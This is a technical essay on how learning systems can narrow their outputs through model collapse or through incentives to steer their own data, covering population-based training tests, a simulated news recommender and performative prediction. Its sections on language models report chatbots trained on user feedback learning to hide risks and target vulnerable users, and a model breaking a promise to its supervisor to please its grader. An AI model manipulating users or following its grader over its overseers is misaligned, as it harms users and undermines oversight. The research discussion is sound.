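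Ordinary training nevertheless moves the learner away from it. On the current step, the lever's expected loss is $1 + p^2$, which has a slope of $2p$, so gradient descent lowers any positive prediction $p$ until it reaches zero. The benefit of crossing 0.5 appears only in the next step's loss, and the update for that step treats the other target's variance as fixed, so it doesn't account for the earlier prediction's effect on that loss.

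Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the technique behind the monthly cull, as an outer loop. It replaces the worst 20% of learners after a fixed number of training steps, called the *interval*. It ranks learners only by their loss on the last step and has no information about the lever. It also makes small random changes to their learning rates, which control how much each update changes a learner.

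The copies include what the learners have learned as well as their settings. In this task a learner's only parameters are its predictions, so if a learner predicting 0.6 does well, the cull can copy the 0.6 directly. Most methods for tuning a learner have less influence. A search that adjusts only settings can favour steering only through settings that happen to produce it.

Learners can get above 0.5 by chance, because each update follows a random draw and high learning rates make their predictions jump around. The advantage in any one comparison is modest: a learner that predicts just over 0.5 and has already switched off the other target's variance has a lower loss than an honest learner on about 66% of steps. A single cull based on one step therefore selects for this behaviour unreliably, but many culls in a row can spread it faster than the gradient removes it.

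### Cooperating with one's own next step

The reinforcement-learning test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it chooses to defect or cooperate, without seeing what it did last time. Its reward depends on both choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

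Whatever the learner did before, defecting raises its reward on the current step by 1/2 and lowers its reward on the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

The names "cooperate" and "defect" are misleading, because defecting is the intended behaviour. The test is for learners that should consider only the present reward, and a learner that cooperates gives up present reward to improve its next situation. The designers want this kind of investment to stay hidden. The learner has a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and it updates that number with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when it has earned a good reward. The *discount factor* is zero, so later rewards don't count.

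Plain learners passed both tests and almost never acted on the hidden incentive. Learners under population-based training often failed. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the reinforcement-learning test and found more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals between culls. A larger population is more likely to include an unusually non-myopic learner for the cull to copy, and a shorter interval gives ordinary training less time to make that learner more myopic.

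They also varied how cooperating affected the learner's immediate reward. In some versions it had no effect, and in others it increased the reward. These versions serve as baselines, because a learner may cooperate through randomness or poor optimisation, and that shouldn't count as a failure caused by the outer loop.

### A longer horizon, or a correlation with the past

The obvious explanation for the failures is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners do. If the interval is ten steps, a learner's score on the tenth step depends on what it did on the ninth. To test this explanation by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced the cull with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

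But population-based training also produced cooperation at an interval of a single step, where it had no horizon longer than one step to exploit. Krueger and colleagues think the method was picking up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably in the row of the table with higher rewards.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the cull copies it over another learner. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it is playing against its own earlier defection, while the new copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. If we continue the example under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 on the step after that and the three cooperators earn 0, so the cull starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. After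 a few more steps, all five are cooperating again. The cull used only one step's reward at a time, but that reward depended partly on the learner's previous action.

Correlation can cause failures even without an outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. When only immediate rewards count, the estimate in this experiment is the action's average reward so far. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But this learner picks at random on only 10% of steps and mostly repeats its previous action. It therefore cooperates mostly after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects mostly after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. The estimate for cooperation can then be at least as high as the estimate for defection.

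In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. In these failed runs, the two estimates stayed close together at around −0.07. The reward table suggests how this can last. A defection after a run of cooperation earns 1/2, which can lift the average for defecting above the average for cooperating. The learner then defects several times in a row, losing 1/2 each time, and the average for defecting drops again. Failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues haven't proved that they last forever.

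To get this result, the experimenters had to contrive the learner's starting state. They gave it a made-up memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a one-step learner can fail, but not that it usually will.

The same mistake is easy to make in a product. Suppose the company averages its assistant's monthly prediction loss by style of suggestion, without recording what each user saw before. Most users who get stock phrases this month also got them last month, and already write that way. The stock-phrase style gets a low loss partly because it changed how these users write, so it is credited for that change even though nobody optimised for anything beyond the current month.

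### Why shortening the horizon isn't a complete answer

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tries to reconcile earlier papers that disagree about whether short horizons make systems safer. It finds that a longer horizon can have three effects:

- More kinds of influence become possible, since some take many steps to carry out.
- Influence has more time to repay its cost. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, but this only becomes worthwhile from the third step.
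- The costs of influence may become visible. Clickbait gets more engagement today but disillusions users about the site, so a system with a horizon of one step chooses it and a system with a longer horizon may not.

The paper also proves a result for a simple case in which a person has one of two sets of preferences, and one action irreversibly changes the first set into the second. If changing the person leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves them unchanged, then changing them is optimal when the horizon is long enough.

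The clickbait example and the advice to keep learners myopic seem to conflict partly because they rely on different definitions of "incentive". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines a system as having an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy changes how their preferences develop, whether or not that change is what earns the reward. Krueger and colleagues count an incentive to change the data only to the extent that the change improves the score. The clickbait system earns its reward from today's click, and the users' later disillusionment only hurts it. So a learner can harm its users even when the correct answer to the third question is that it isn't credited for changing its data. A company that cares about the harm has to measure it separately.

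### A simulated news site

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, but they don't simulate users. Krueger and colleagues therefore simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits the site, and more loyal types visit more often. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts one article at the top. That type of user becomes more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic always rises.

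Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners that trained separately with 20 learners that also went through a cull every ten steps, with accuracy as the score. They ran 20 trials with matching random seeds and didn't tune any settings, so the cull only copied the more accurate networks over the less accurate ones.

With the cull, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and interests moved further overall. These differences between the trials with and without the cull are the evidence of an incentive. The audience's collapse to a single type of user, usually within a few hundred steps, is not evidence of one, because the simulation changes its users whatever method trains the recommender.

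That difference might still be just a side effect of better predictions, because a better recommender shows people articles that they like more, which changes their loyalty faster. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the learners with the cull caused more shift than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive.

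This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. A plain learner takes longer to reach a given accuracy, so its users have had more time to drift. That could explain why the shifts are smaller with the cull at low accuracy, but not why they are larger above 60%. Accuracy also depends partly on the shift, because a more uniform audience is easier to predict, so two learners with equal accuracy may have reached it through different combinations of skill and influence.

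The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings. It held as long as user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests (the main trials used rates of 0.03 and 0.003). Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests have to change smoothly because otherwise the learners must keep relearning the task and the cull has little to exploit.

The simulation shows that a developer can keep the same network, training method and score, add a cull, and get more shift. It doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real site, or whether there would be one, because its designers decided how people respond to articles. For example, the simulated readers never get bored with a topic, as real readers can. Results also don't always carry over from one toy environment to another. Context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel environments,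 greatly reduced steering in the unit tests but made no clear difference to the shift on the simulated news site.

A team with a real system can use the unit tests as a template. It can run its whole learning process on them, including whatever process chooses between versions, and then repeat the run with the selection step turned off. If the team tests only the inner training, it will probably get a pass, but that is little evidence about the whole process.

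### What tests on language models have found

These tests examine how a learner learns, so they don't work in their original form on a language model that has finished training. One could describe the dilemma in a prompt, but the model might cooperate because of the wording, or because people in its training text cooperate in similar stories. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the model on the game with one-step rewards and see which action it settles on.

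Looking ahead is different from steering. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes models that don't think about the future from models that place no value on it. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game may have to work out several later moves, because the player did. A model choosing between "a" and "an" needs some idea of the word that follows. In both cases, the model uses a forecast of what comes later to improve its present prediction. When it trains on a fixed file of human text, its predictions can't change the later words to make them easier to predict.

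In reinforcement learning on conversations, a model's first message can affect how the user responds to its second. *MONA* (2025) describes the usual objective as the sum of present and future rewards. Under that objective, training can credit a message for its effect on the user.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to this. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, a user who is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice and then decides. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation, and can then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and a much larger share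 of users went ahead.

All three incentives can be identified in that setting: the chatbot's advice changes the user, the changed user gives better ratings, and training favours the advice that led to them. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the whole loop takes place within a two-turn conversation. Each conversation starts from a newly generated situation, so the chatbot's influence on one user doesn't carry over into the next round of training. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to change the source of its feedback within an episode, but it doesn't show a model preparing easier data for its successor.

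They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. However, training was unstable at those lengths, and they attributed the result to a weak optimiser. The result is therefore not good evidence that long horizons are harmless.

They also studied a setting where the chatbot acted as a therapist and only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users and behave badly only with them. It exploited a weakness they already had, so this isn't steering. But steering could be just as selective, and a team testing for it might find almost no effect if it measured the average across all users.

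Whether correlation between learners leads to cooperation depends on how training compares them. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the experimenters trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The experimenters sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

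Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator averages −0.07 points and each defector 1.07, so training reinforces defection, although the group would do better if everyone cooperated. After this training, the model was also 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of choice. That theory recommends defecting in this game because one's choice can't cause the copy's. In Kimi's training, all the attempts in the group share the benefit of each other's cooperation, so comparing them cancels it out, whereas a learner in the unit test keeps the benefit of its own earlier cooperation. The game has no later data to influence, so it bears only on the correlation mechanism.

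The most direct recent study of what training teaches a model about its score is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether models act on what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, even when users or developers want something else. They took snapshots from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and users or company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

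The difference in style between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows. The documents need to set the grader against someone else, because documents about the grader alone might lead the model to infer that its users wanted the same thing. As the run went on, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's preference, while conflicts between the other parties affected them much less.

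The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A snapshot from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so it's unclear how general the trend is.

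These results are evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader, but not that models shape their future data. The grader's preferences were fixed in the documents, and a model could satisfy them only by adapting its current output. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker aims for a high reward on the current episode, and making next month's training data easier would not raise that reward.

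The method could be adapted to test for steering of future data, though. One copy of a model could learn from documents that developers will later score it on data that includes its outputs, and another copy could learn that developers will discard its outputs. If the first copy then wrote more predictably than the second, and the difference grew over a training run that scored the model on data it had influenced, that would be direct evidence of steering.

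## Separating the two when both show up as narrowing

A developer who sees a system's outputs narrow can rarely rerun the whole learning process to find the cause. Usually they have only a record of falling variety, often with a falling loss, and either problem can produce that record. Research on *performative prediction*, which studies models that change the data they predict, provides a precise way to state the difference. It also suggests interventions that should affect only one of the problems.

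### Fitting the data and moving the data

If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges that customer more interest, which makes a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a framework for such cases by letting the data distribution depend on the model in use. Let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that arise while model $\phi$ is in use. In textbook machine learning, $\phi$ does not affect the data. A deployed model is used on data it has influenced, so its loss in use is $L(\theta,\theta)$.

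Suppose a developer replaces $\phi$ with $\theta$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, split the new model's loss into two parts:

$$L(\theta,\theta) = \underbrace{L(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{L(\theta,\theta)-L(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{steering}}$$

The first part, learning, is the new model's loss on the current data. The second part, steering, is the change in its loss caused by moving the data. In the monthly cull story, the assistant with the stock phrases has a learning part of 4 bits per word and a steering part of −0.4.

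This split is only bookkeeping. The steering part is negative whenever the data have become easier for the model, even if nothing rewarded the model for that. To find out what a training method responds to, we need the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in the model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write it as a sum of two terms:

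$$\nabla L(\theta,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is an example from the data that the model induces, $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on it, and $p_\theta(z)$ is its probability in that data. The first term measures how a change in the model would alter its fit to fixed data. The second measures how the change would make low-loss examples more or less common, with the loss on each example held fixed.

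Ordinary retraining collects data, improves the fit and repeats, so it follows only the first term. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who sets profit margins. If sales stayed fixed, a higher margin would always bring in more money, so following the first term always means raising prices. Only the second term accounts for the customers who would leave.

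Ignoring the second term can also make the loss worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) has an example in which the data centre on a multiple of the model's prediction. If the multiple is 2, the loss is lowest at a prediction of zero, but each retraining doubles the prediction, moving it further from zero.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it induces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces. If $L(\theta,\theta')$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on the data induced by $\theta'$, a stable model $\theta_{PS}$ minimises $L(\theta,\theta_{PS})$ over all $\theta$, while an optimal one minimises $L(\theta,\theta)$.

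Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For illustration, assume the coin has a 70% chance of heads when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. The stable model predicts 75%, which matches the real chance. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the real chance rises only to 77%. Although this prediction overshoots the real chance, it makes the outcome more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

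Retraining on data from the optimal model would pull its prediction back down. So if a deployed model keeps differing from the best refit to its own data, and the difference makes the data easier to predict, something may be rewarding the model for steering that data. An undertrained or outdated model would also differ from the refit, so this pattern only justifies investigating further.

A developer can check stability with data from one deployed model. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, checking optimality means comparing every possible model on the data it induces. The monthly cull makes a small version of that comparison by ranking twenty assistants, each by its loss on what its own users wrote, $L(\theta,\theta)$. The cull can therefore act on the second term of the gradient even if no one has written that term down.

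### Why a narrow model predicts its own data well

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat model collapse as a variant of ordinary retraining, and the first term of the gradient is enough to produce it. The Gaussian chain, in which each round fits a bell curve to samples from the last one, makes this exact. The chain's data have the model's own distribution, so its average loss on them is

$$\log_2\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

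and halving the standard deviation $\sigma$ lowers the loss by one bit. The model already fits its own data perfectly, so the first term is zero whatever $\sigma$ is. The second term always favours a smaller $\sigma$. Every Gaussian is therefore stable and none is optimal, because a narrower one always has a lower loss.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves a similar result for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. With an unlimited corpus, retraining leaves infinitely many text distributions unchanged.

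An ordinary chain moves only because it estimates the first term from a finite sample and gets it slightly wrong. With 100 samples per round, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after a hundred rounds, as calculated earlier. By then, its loss on its own data has fallen by about 0.73 bits, and its loss on the original data has risen by at least half a bit. Both changes depend only on the chain's final curve. A chain that reached the same curve because something selected for narrowness would have the same losses, so we can't determine the cause from either one.

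### Ten chains, with and without selection

The next example is an illustration worked out by calculation. Ten Gaussian chains start from the same curve. In every round, each chain draws 100 numbers from its current curve and fits its next curve to them. The three versions of the example differ only in what happens at the end of the round.

| At the end of each round | Typical fall in log-variance per round | Typical variance left after ten rounds |
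|---|---|---|
| Leave the chains alone | 0.01 | 90% |
| Keep the chain whose data are easiest to predict and copy it over the other nine | 0.23 | 10% |
| Keep a chain chosen at random and copy it over the other nine | 0.01 | 90% |

The data that are easiest to predict are the sample with the smallest variance. From one round to the next, a chain's log-variance changes by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/99} \approx 0.14$. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a fall of about $0.01 + 1.54 \times 0.14 \approx 0.23$. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because the changes are a little skewed.)

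Sampling error makes some chains narrower and others wider, and the selection step keeps the narrowest without changing how any chain fits its data. This works even if the chains can't look ahead.

The random version is a better comparison than leaving the chains alone. Copying one chain over the rest makes all ten identical, so a team that pooled the chains' outputs would see variety fall even if the survivor were chosen at random. The random version keeps the same amount of copying and removes only the link between a chain's score and its survival. With these numbers, five rounds would usually be enough to tell the two apart, because the expected gap in log-variance is then about 1.1, roughly three times its chance variation.

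The speed of narrowing alone can't identify the cause. Suppose nobody selects anything, but the sampler multiplies the variance by 0.8 before drawing each sample, as the image generators of Alemohammad and colleagues do when $\lambda$ is 0.8. The log-variance then falls by 0.22 per round from the biased sampling and 0.01 from the finite sample, for a total of 0.23, the same rate as with selection. Choosing survivors at random would leave this rate unchanged, but would remove nearly all the narrowing caused by selection. A single snapshot is even less informative, because a chain with 10% of its variance left may have been through ten rounds of selection or about 230 rounds of finite sampling alone.

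### Each problem alone, both together, and neither

Riis gives a clear case of collapse alone. He fitted a model of three-word sequences to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, generated 120,000 tokens, refitted the model to that output, and repeated this for ten generations. Rare contexts disappeared, and the model increasingly had to fall back on shorter ones, which made its text more generic. Riis compares this to genetic drift, in which rare gene variants disappear from a small population even though nothing selects against them.

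An incentive can also operate without collapse. In the prediction test with the lever, Krueger and colleagues found that learners under population-based training often gave up accuracy on one number to remove the variance of another. The environment draws both numbers afresh at every step, so no model trains on another model's outputs and no errors pass from one model to the next. If the learner lowers its prediction for the lever again, the other number regains its full variance on the next step. An idiom lost to collapse stays lost until someone supplies it from outside. Reversibility is therefore a useful clue to which problem is present, though some steering is permanent too, since users who have left a news site may never return.

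Both problems occur in the ten chains with selection, and at the writing-assistant company if it runs its monthly cull and trains each version on what users publish. Small training samples leave some versions with fewer rare phrasings than others, and the cull favours those versions because their users' text is easier to predict.

A model that forecasts river levels from gauges has neither problem, because its forecasts don't affect the river and never enter its training data. Its data may still narrow. In a run of dry years the levels would vary less and the loss would fall. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for such outside changes by treating the data in each round as a mixture:

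$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $D(\theta)$ responds to the model, $P_t$ changes for other reasons, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the data that comes from $P_t$. In the river example, $\alpha_t = 1$. Most products have an $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. For example, a fashion for shorter emails could narrow a writing assistant's data regardless of what the assistant did.

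### Changing the data without being credited for it

A model can strongly influence its data even if nothing rewards that influence. This is auto-induced shift without an incentive, and it may occur with or without collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and features those with high predictions. People then watch these videos for longer because the platform featured them. When the platform retrains, it fits its model to the completed viewing records, and no part of that process compares models by how much they changed what people watched.

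Curation makes the label harder to apply. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model offers several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model imitates the picks. Meanwhile, the users' tastes drift towards the average of what the model produces. If training uses only these picks, an item with a large enough head start takes over completely and the users' tastes settle on it, so the outcome depends on the starting point. If a large enough share of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference set, the system instead reaches the same mix of items from any starting point.

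Each retraining in this loop only imitates a finished set of picks, as in collapse. But earlier outputs changed the tastes behind those picks, so an output can become more common partly because of its effect on users. Credit might therefore enter at the picking step, which a team would have to examine as a possible outer loop. Seeing the model and the tastes narrow together wouldn't show whether it is one.

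### Interventions that should tell them apart

The most informative experiments change one part of the system, chosen because the result should differ depending on which problem is present. The predictions below assume that everything else stays the same.

| Intervention | Expected if there is only collapse | Expected if the process credits steering | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples in each round | Narrowing slows, in proportion to the sample size in the Gaussian case | Steering continues, and selection may become more accurate | Biased sampling narrows outputs at any sample size; selection among versions that differ only by chance also slows |
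| Fresh real data in each round | Narrowing slows or stops, and lost items can return | The benefit of steering shrinks but usually remains | Text that people wrote under the model's influence isn't fresh; scoring only on untouched data removes the benefit |
| A longer credit horizon | No change | More steering, as later benefits start to count | Steering can appear at a horizon of one step; a longer horizon can also expose its costs |
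| Shuffled credit | No change | Narrowing falls to its rate without selection | Shuffling one selection step leaves credit from other parts of the process |
| A stronger learner | Usually less narrowing, because fitting errors shrink | More steering, if the incentive is revealed | A larger model sometimes deteriorates faster; a weak learner may not find the incentive |

The *more samples* test clearly separates the two problems only if the versions differ in some lasting habit, such as a preference for stock phrases. In the ten-chain example, they differ only by chance. Raising the sample size from 100 to 10,000 would slow narrowing to about a hundredth of its former rate without selection and about a tenth with it. A team that expected the larger sample to have no effect on narrowing with selection would misread the result.

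*Fresh real data* dilutes a model's influence on its data. In Lee and Zrnic's framework, if a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from outside, the bound on how much of an error carries over to the next round is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. Hardt also proves that, in an idealised language model, a steady supply of real data removes the effect of the starting point. But a model can still get credit for its remaining influence on the data. Suppose a tenth of the data used to score each Gaussian chain came from the original curve and the rest from the chain itself. If the chain's mean stayed correct, its expected loss would fall as it narrowed until its variance was a tenth of the original, so selection would favour narrowing to that point.

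A system can also drift more slowly without changing direction. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight open models for five generations on a shared pool of one another's text. The models drifted together towards a style with fewer function words. When human text made up a quarter or half of the pool, they drifted more slowly in the same direction. "Steers" in the title refers to one model's text pulling the others towards its own style, but the abstract's description of the experiment doesn't report any model doing this.

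The company could test a *longer credit horizon* by scoring its assistants' users a month after they received suggestions instead of a day, while culling as often as before. Culling less often would be a poor substitute because it would also give ordinary training more time to undo any steering between culls.

The company could choose survivors at random by using *shuffled credit*. It would score its twenty assistants as usual, then randomly reassign the scores before deciding which four to replace. It would keep the training data, the number of copies and the monthly schedule the same. If text narrowed equally fast with shuffled and true scores, culling by score would not be causing the narrowing. The test could still miss an incentive that enters elsewhere, such as through running averages inside each learner that credit an action for the situation it was taken in.

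Context swapping also breaks the link between a learner's influence and its survival, but less completely than randomising the scores does. In the prisoner's dilemma test, Krueger and colleagues still saw cooperation as much as 20% of the time when they used ten learners and culled after every step. A team that wants a diagnosis should therefore randomise the scores rather than swap contexts.

Using a *stronger learner* is the least reliable of the five interventions. Hodel and West's larger model declined more steeply, which an observer could mistake for a stronger model exploiting an incentive. The opposite mistake is possible in the news simulation, where testing only low-accuracy learners would have made the cull look harmless.

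### Why measuring influence doesn't establish credit

Several methods can detect that a model is changing its data, but a positive result isn't enough to show that the model has an incentive to do so. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, CheckerBoard. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that divides the examples into blocks, gives each block a label, and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If the kinds of example that arrive shift along with the labels, the predictions are influencing the data.

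In simulations, the method usually detected strong influence, and it raised false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs. It failed on a credit-card dataset in which only 0.172% of the examples belonged to the rarer class. It also requires deliberately giving some people wrong predictions, which could be unethical in medicine or lending.

The checkerboard pattern doesn't learn, so no process can be crediting it for its influence, but the method still detects that influence. A positive result shows what the outputs can change, but not whether the change would improve a learner's score or whether any part of training would register the improvement.

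Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested a standard detector that raises an alarm when a model's error rises. It missed the model's influence in every scenario they tried, because feedback can leave the error unchanged or even lower it. A team that monitors only for rising error on live data could miss both problems discussed here, since a narrowing model gets better at predicting its own data.

Hardt's method needs no special predictions. It estimates a model's influence from two successive rounds of ordinary retraining. In the simplest version, the average time that people watch a video is $s + \beta f$, where $f$ is the platform's prediction, $s$ is a part that doesn't depend on the prediction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the model's influence. Retraining with squared error sets the next prediction to this average:

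$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}$$

Suppose $s$ is 10 minutes, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the first prediction is zero. The next two predictions are 10 and 15 minutes, and the formula gives $\beta = 5/10 = 0.5$. The platform can also calculate, without waiting, that the prediction will settle at $10/(1-0.5) = 20$ minutes. With many videos, Hardt's formula combines the changes in all their predictions into one estimate of $\beta$.

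The platform in this example has a strong influence on its data but no incentive to use it. If the variance of watch times doesn't depend on the prediction, the expected squared error is that variance plus $(10 - 0.5f)^2$. The error is lowest at $f = 20$ minutes, where ordinary retraining also ends up, so steering would gain nothing. In the coin example the influence is smaller, with $\beta = 0.2$, but there is an incentive because a more extreme prediction makes the coin less random. The size of $\beta$ therefore doesn't show whether steering would help.

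The estimate also assumes that each new model is simply the best fit to the previous model's data. If a cull or other selection step changed the predictions too, they would no longer follow the formula, and $\beta$ would include part of the effect of selection.

Changes in the outside world cause a similar error. If a school holiday raised $s$ from 10 to 13 minutes before the second retraining, the predictions would be 0, 10 and 18. The formula would give an influence of 0.8 and a resting point of 50 minutes, but the true resting point would be 26 minutes even if the holiday never ended. Hardt notes that the method can't isolate the model's influence when conditions vary over time, unless one knows something about how they vary.

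A model gets credit for its influence on the data when the learning process measures that influence and uses it to choose the next model. Hamaguchi and colleagues' algorithm does this deliberately. It deploys slightly altered versions of a model, measures how the data change with each, and adds the result to the update as the second term of the gradient. This is what the seller intends, because prices should take account of the customers who would leave. The basic algorithm needs two extra deployments per parameter for every update, so nobody is likely to run it on a large language model by accident.

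A company could make a cruder version of the same update by choosing which writing assistant to ship. If its analysts only estimate how each version affects its users' text and publish the figures, no version is rewarded for its effect. But if managers then use those figures to ship the version whose users have become easiest to predict, the measurement becomes part of an outer loop that selects for making users predictable.

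## Choosing a fix for collapse and checking what it does to incentives

Most remedies for model collapse change a model's training data, but an incentive to steer comes from the data that the developer uses to decide which model to keep. The writing-assistant company trains the successor on a web scrape and ranks the twenty versions using a month of user text. Even if the company removed every synthetic sentence from the scrape, the monthly selection would still reward stock phrases. Anyone choosing a remedy therefore needs to check both whether it slows collapse and whether it changes the score used to select versions.

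### Keep the original data

The cheapest remedy is to save the text from before the loop began and include it in every later training set. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, prove a bound on a model's error that shows how much this can achieve. One part of the bound tracks how far the data drift. If a share $\alpha$ of every training set is original data, then after $i$ rounds this part equals the error of a single round multiplied by

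$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^i}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the factor approaches $i$, so the error after a hundred rounds is about a hundred times the error from one. With 10% original data, the factor never exceeds 10. With 1%, it can approach 100 and has already reached 63 after a hundred rounds, so such a small share of original data guarantees little protection. The bound also assumes that changing one original example barely alters the model's outputs many rounds later, a property that Fu and colleagues call recursive stability.

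An archive can't restore text it never contained. If the company's original scrape held ten million sentences, there is a 37% chance that it missed the one-in-ten-million idiom, and reusing that scrape every round won't help. Storing an archive costs little, but it goes out of date, and a model that relies heavily on old text will be worse at describing anything that has happened since.

An archive also fails to protect a model that learns partly from a collapsing one. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent a group of models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its outputs. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. In one of their examples, a model learns from a source that never changes and from another model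 that retrains only on itself. It collapses despite the stable source because it keeps learning from the other model's growing errors. For a model to be safe, every model it learns from needs its own path back to stable data. A developer who buys synthetic data should therefore ask what the supplier's model trained on.

### Accumulate

The early collapse experiments mostly *replaced* the existing data with each round's outputs. On the web, data *accumulate*, because old pages mostly stay up while new ones appear. In the best-known comparison of the two regimes, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The training data came from TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. After each round, they sampled a new dataset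 of the same size from the latest model. They either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data, then trained a new model from scratch.

The table gives the loss on held-out stories, which is best compared within a row.

| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
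| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M, temperature 1 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42M, temperature 1 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 125M, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

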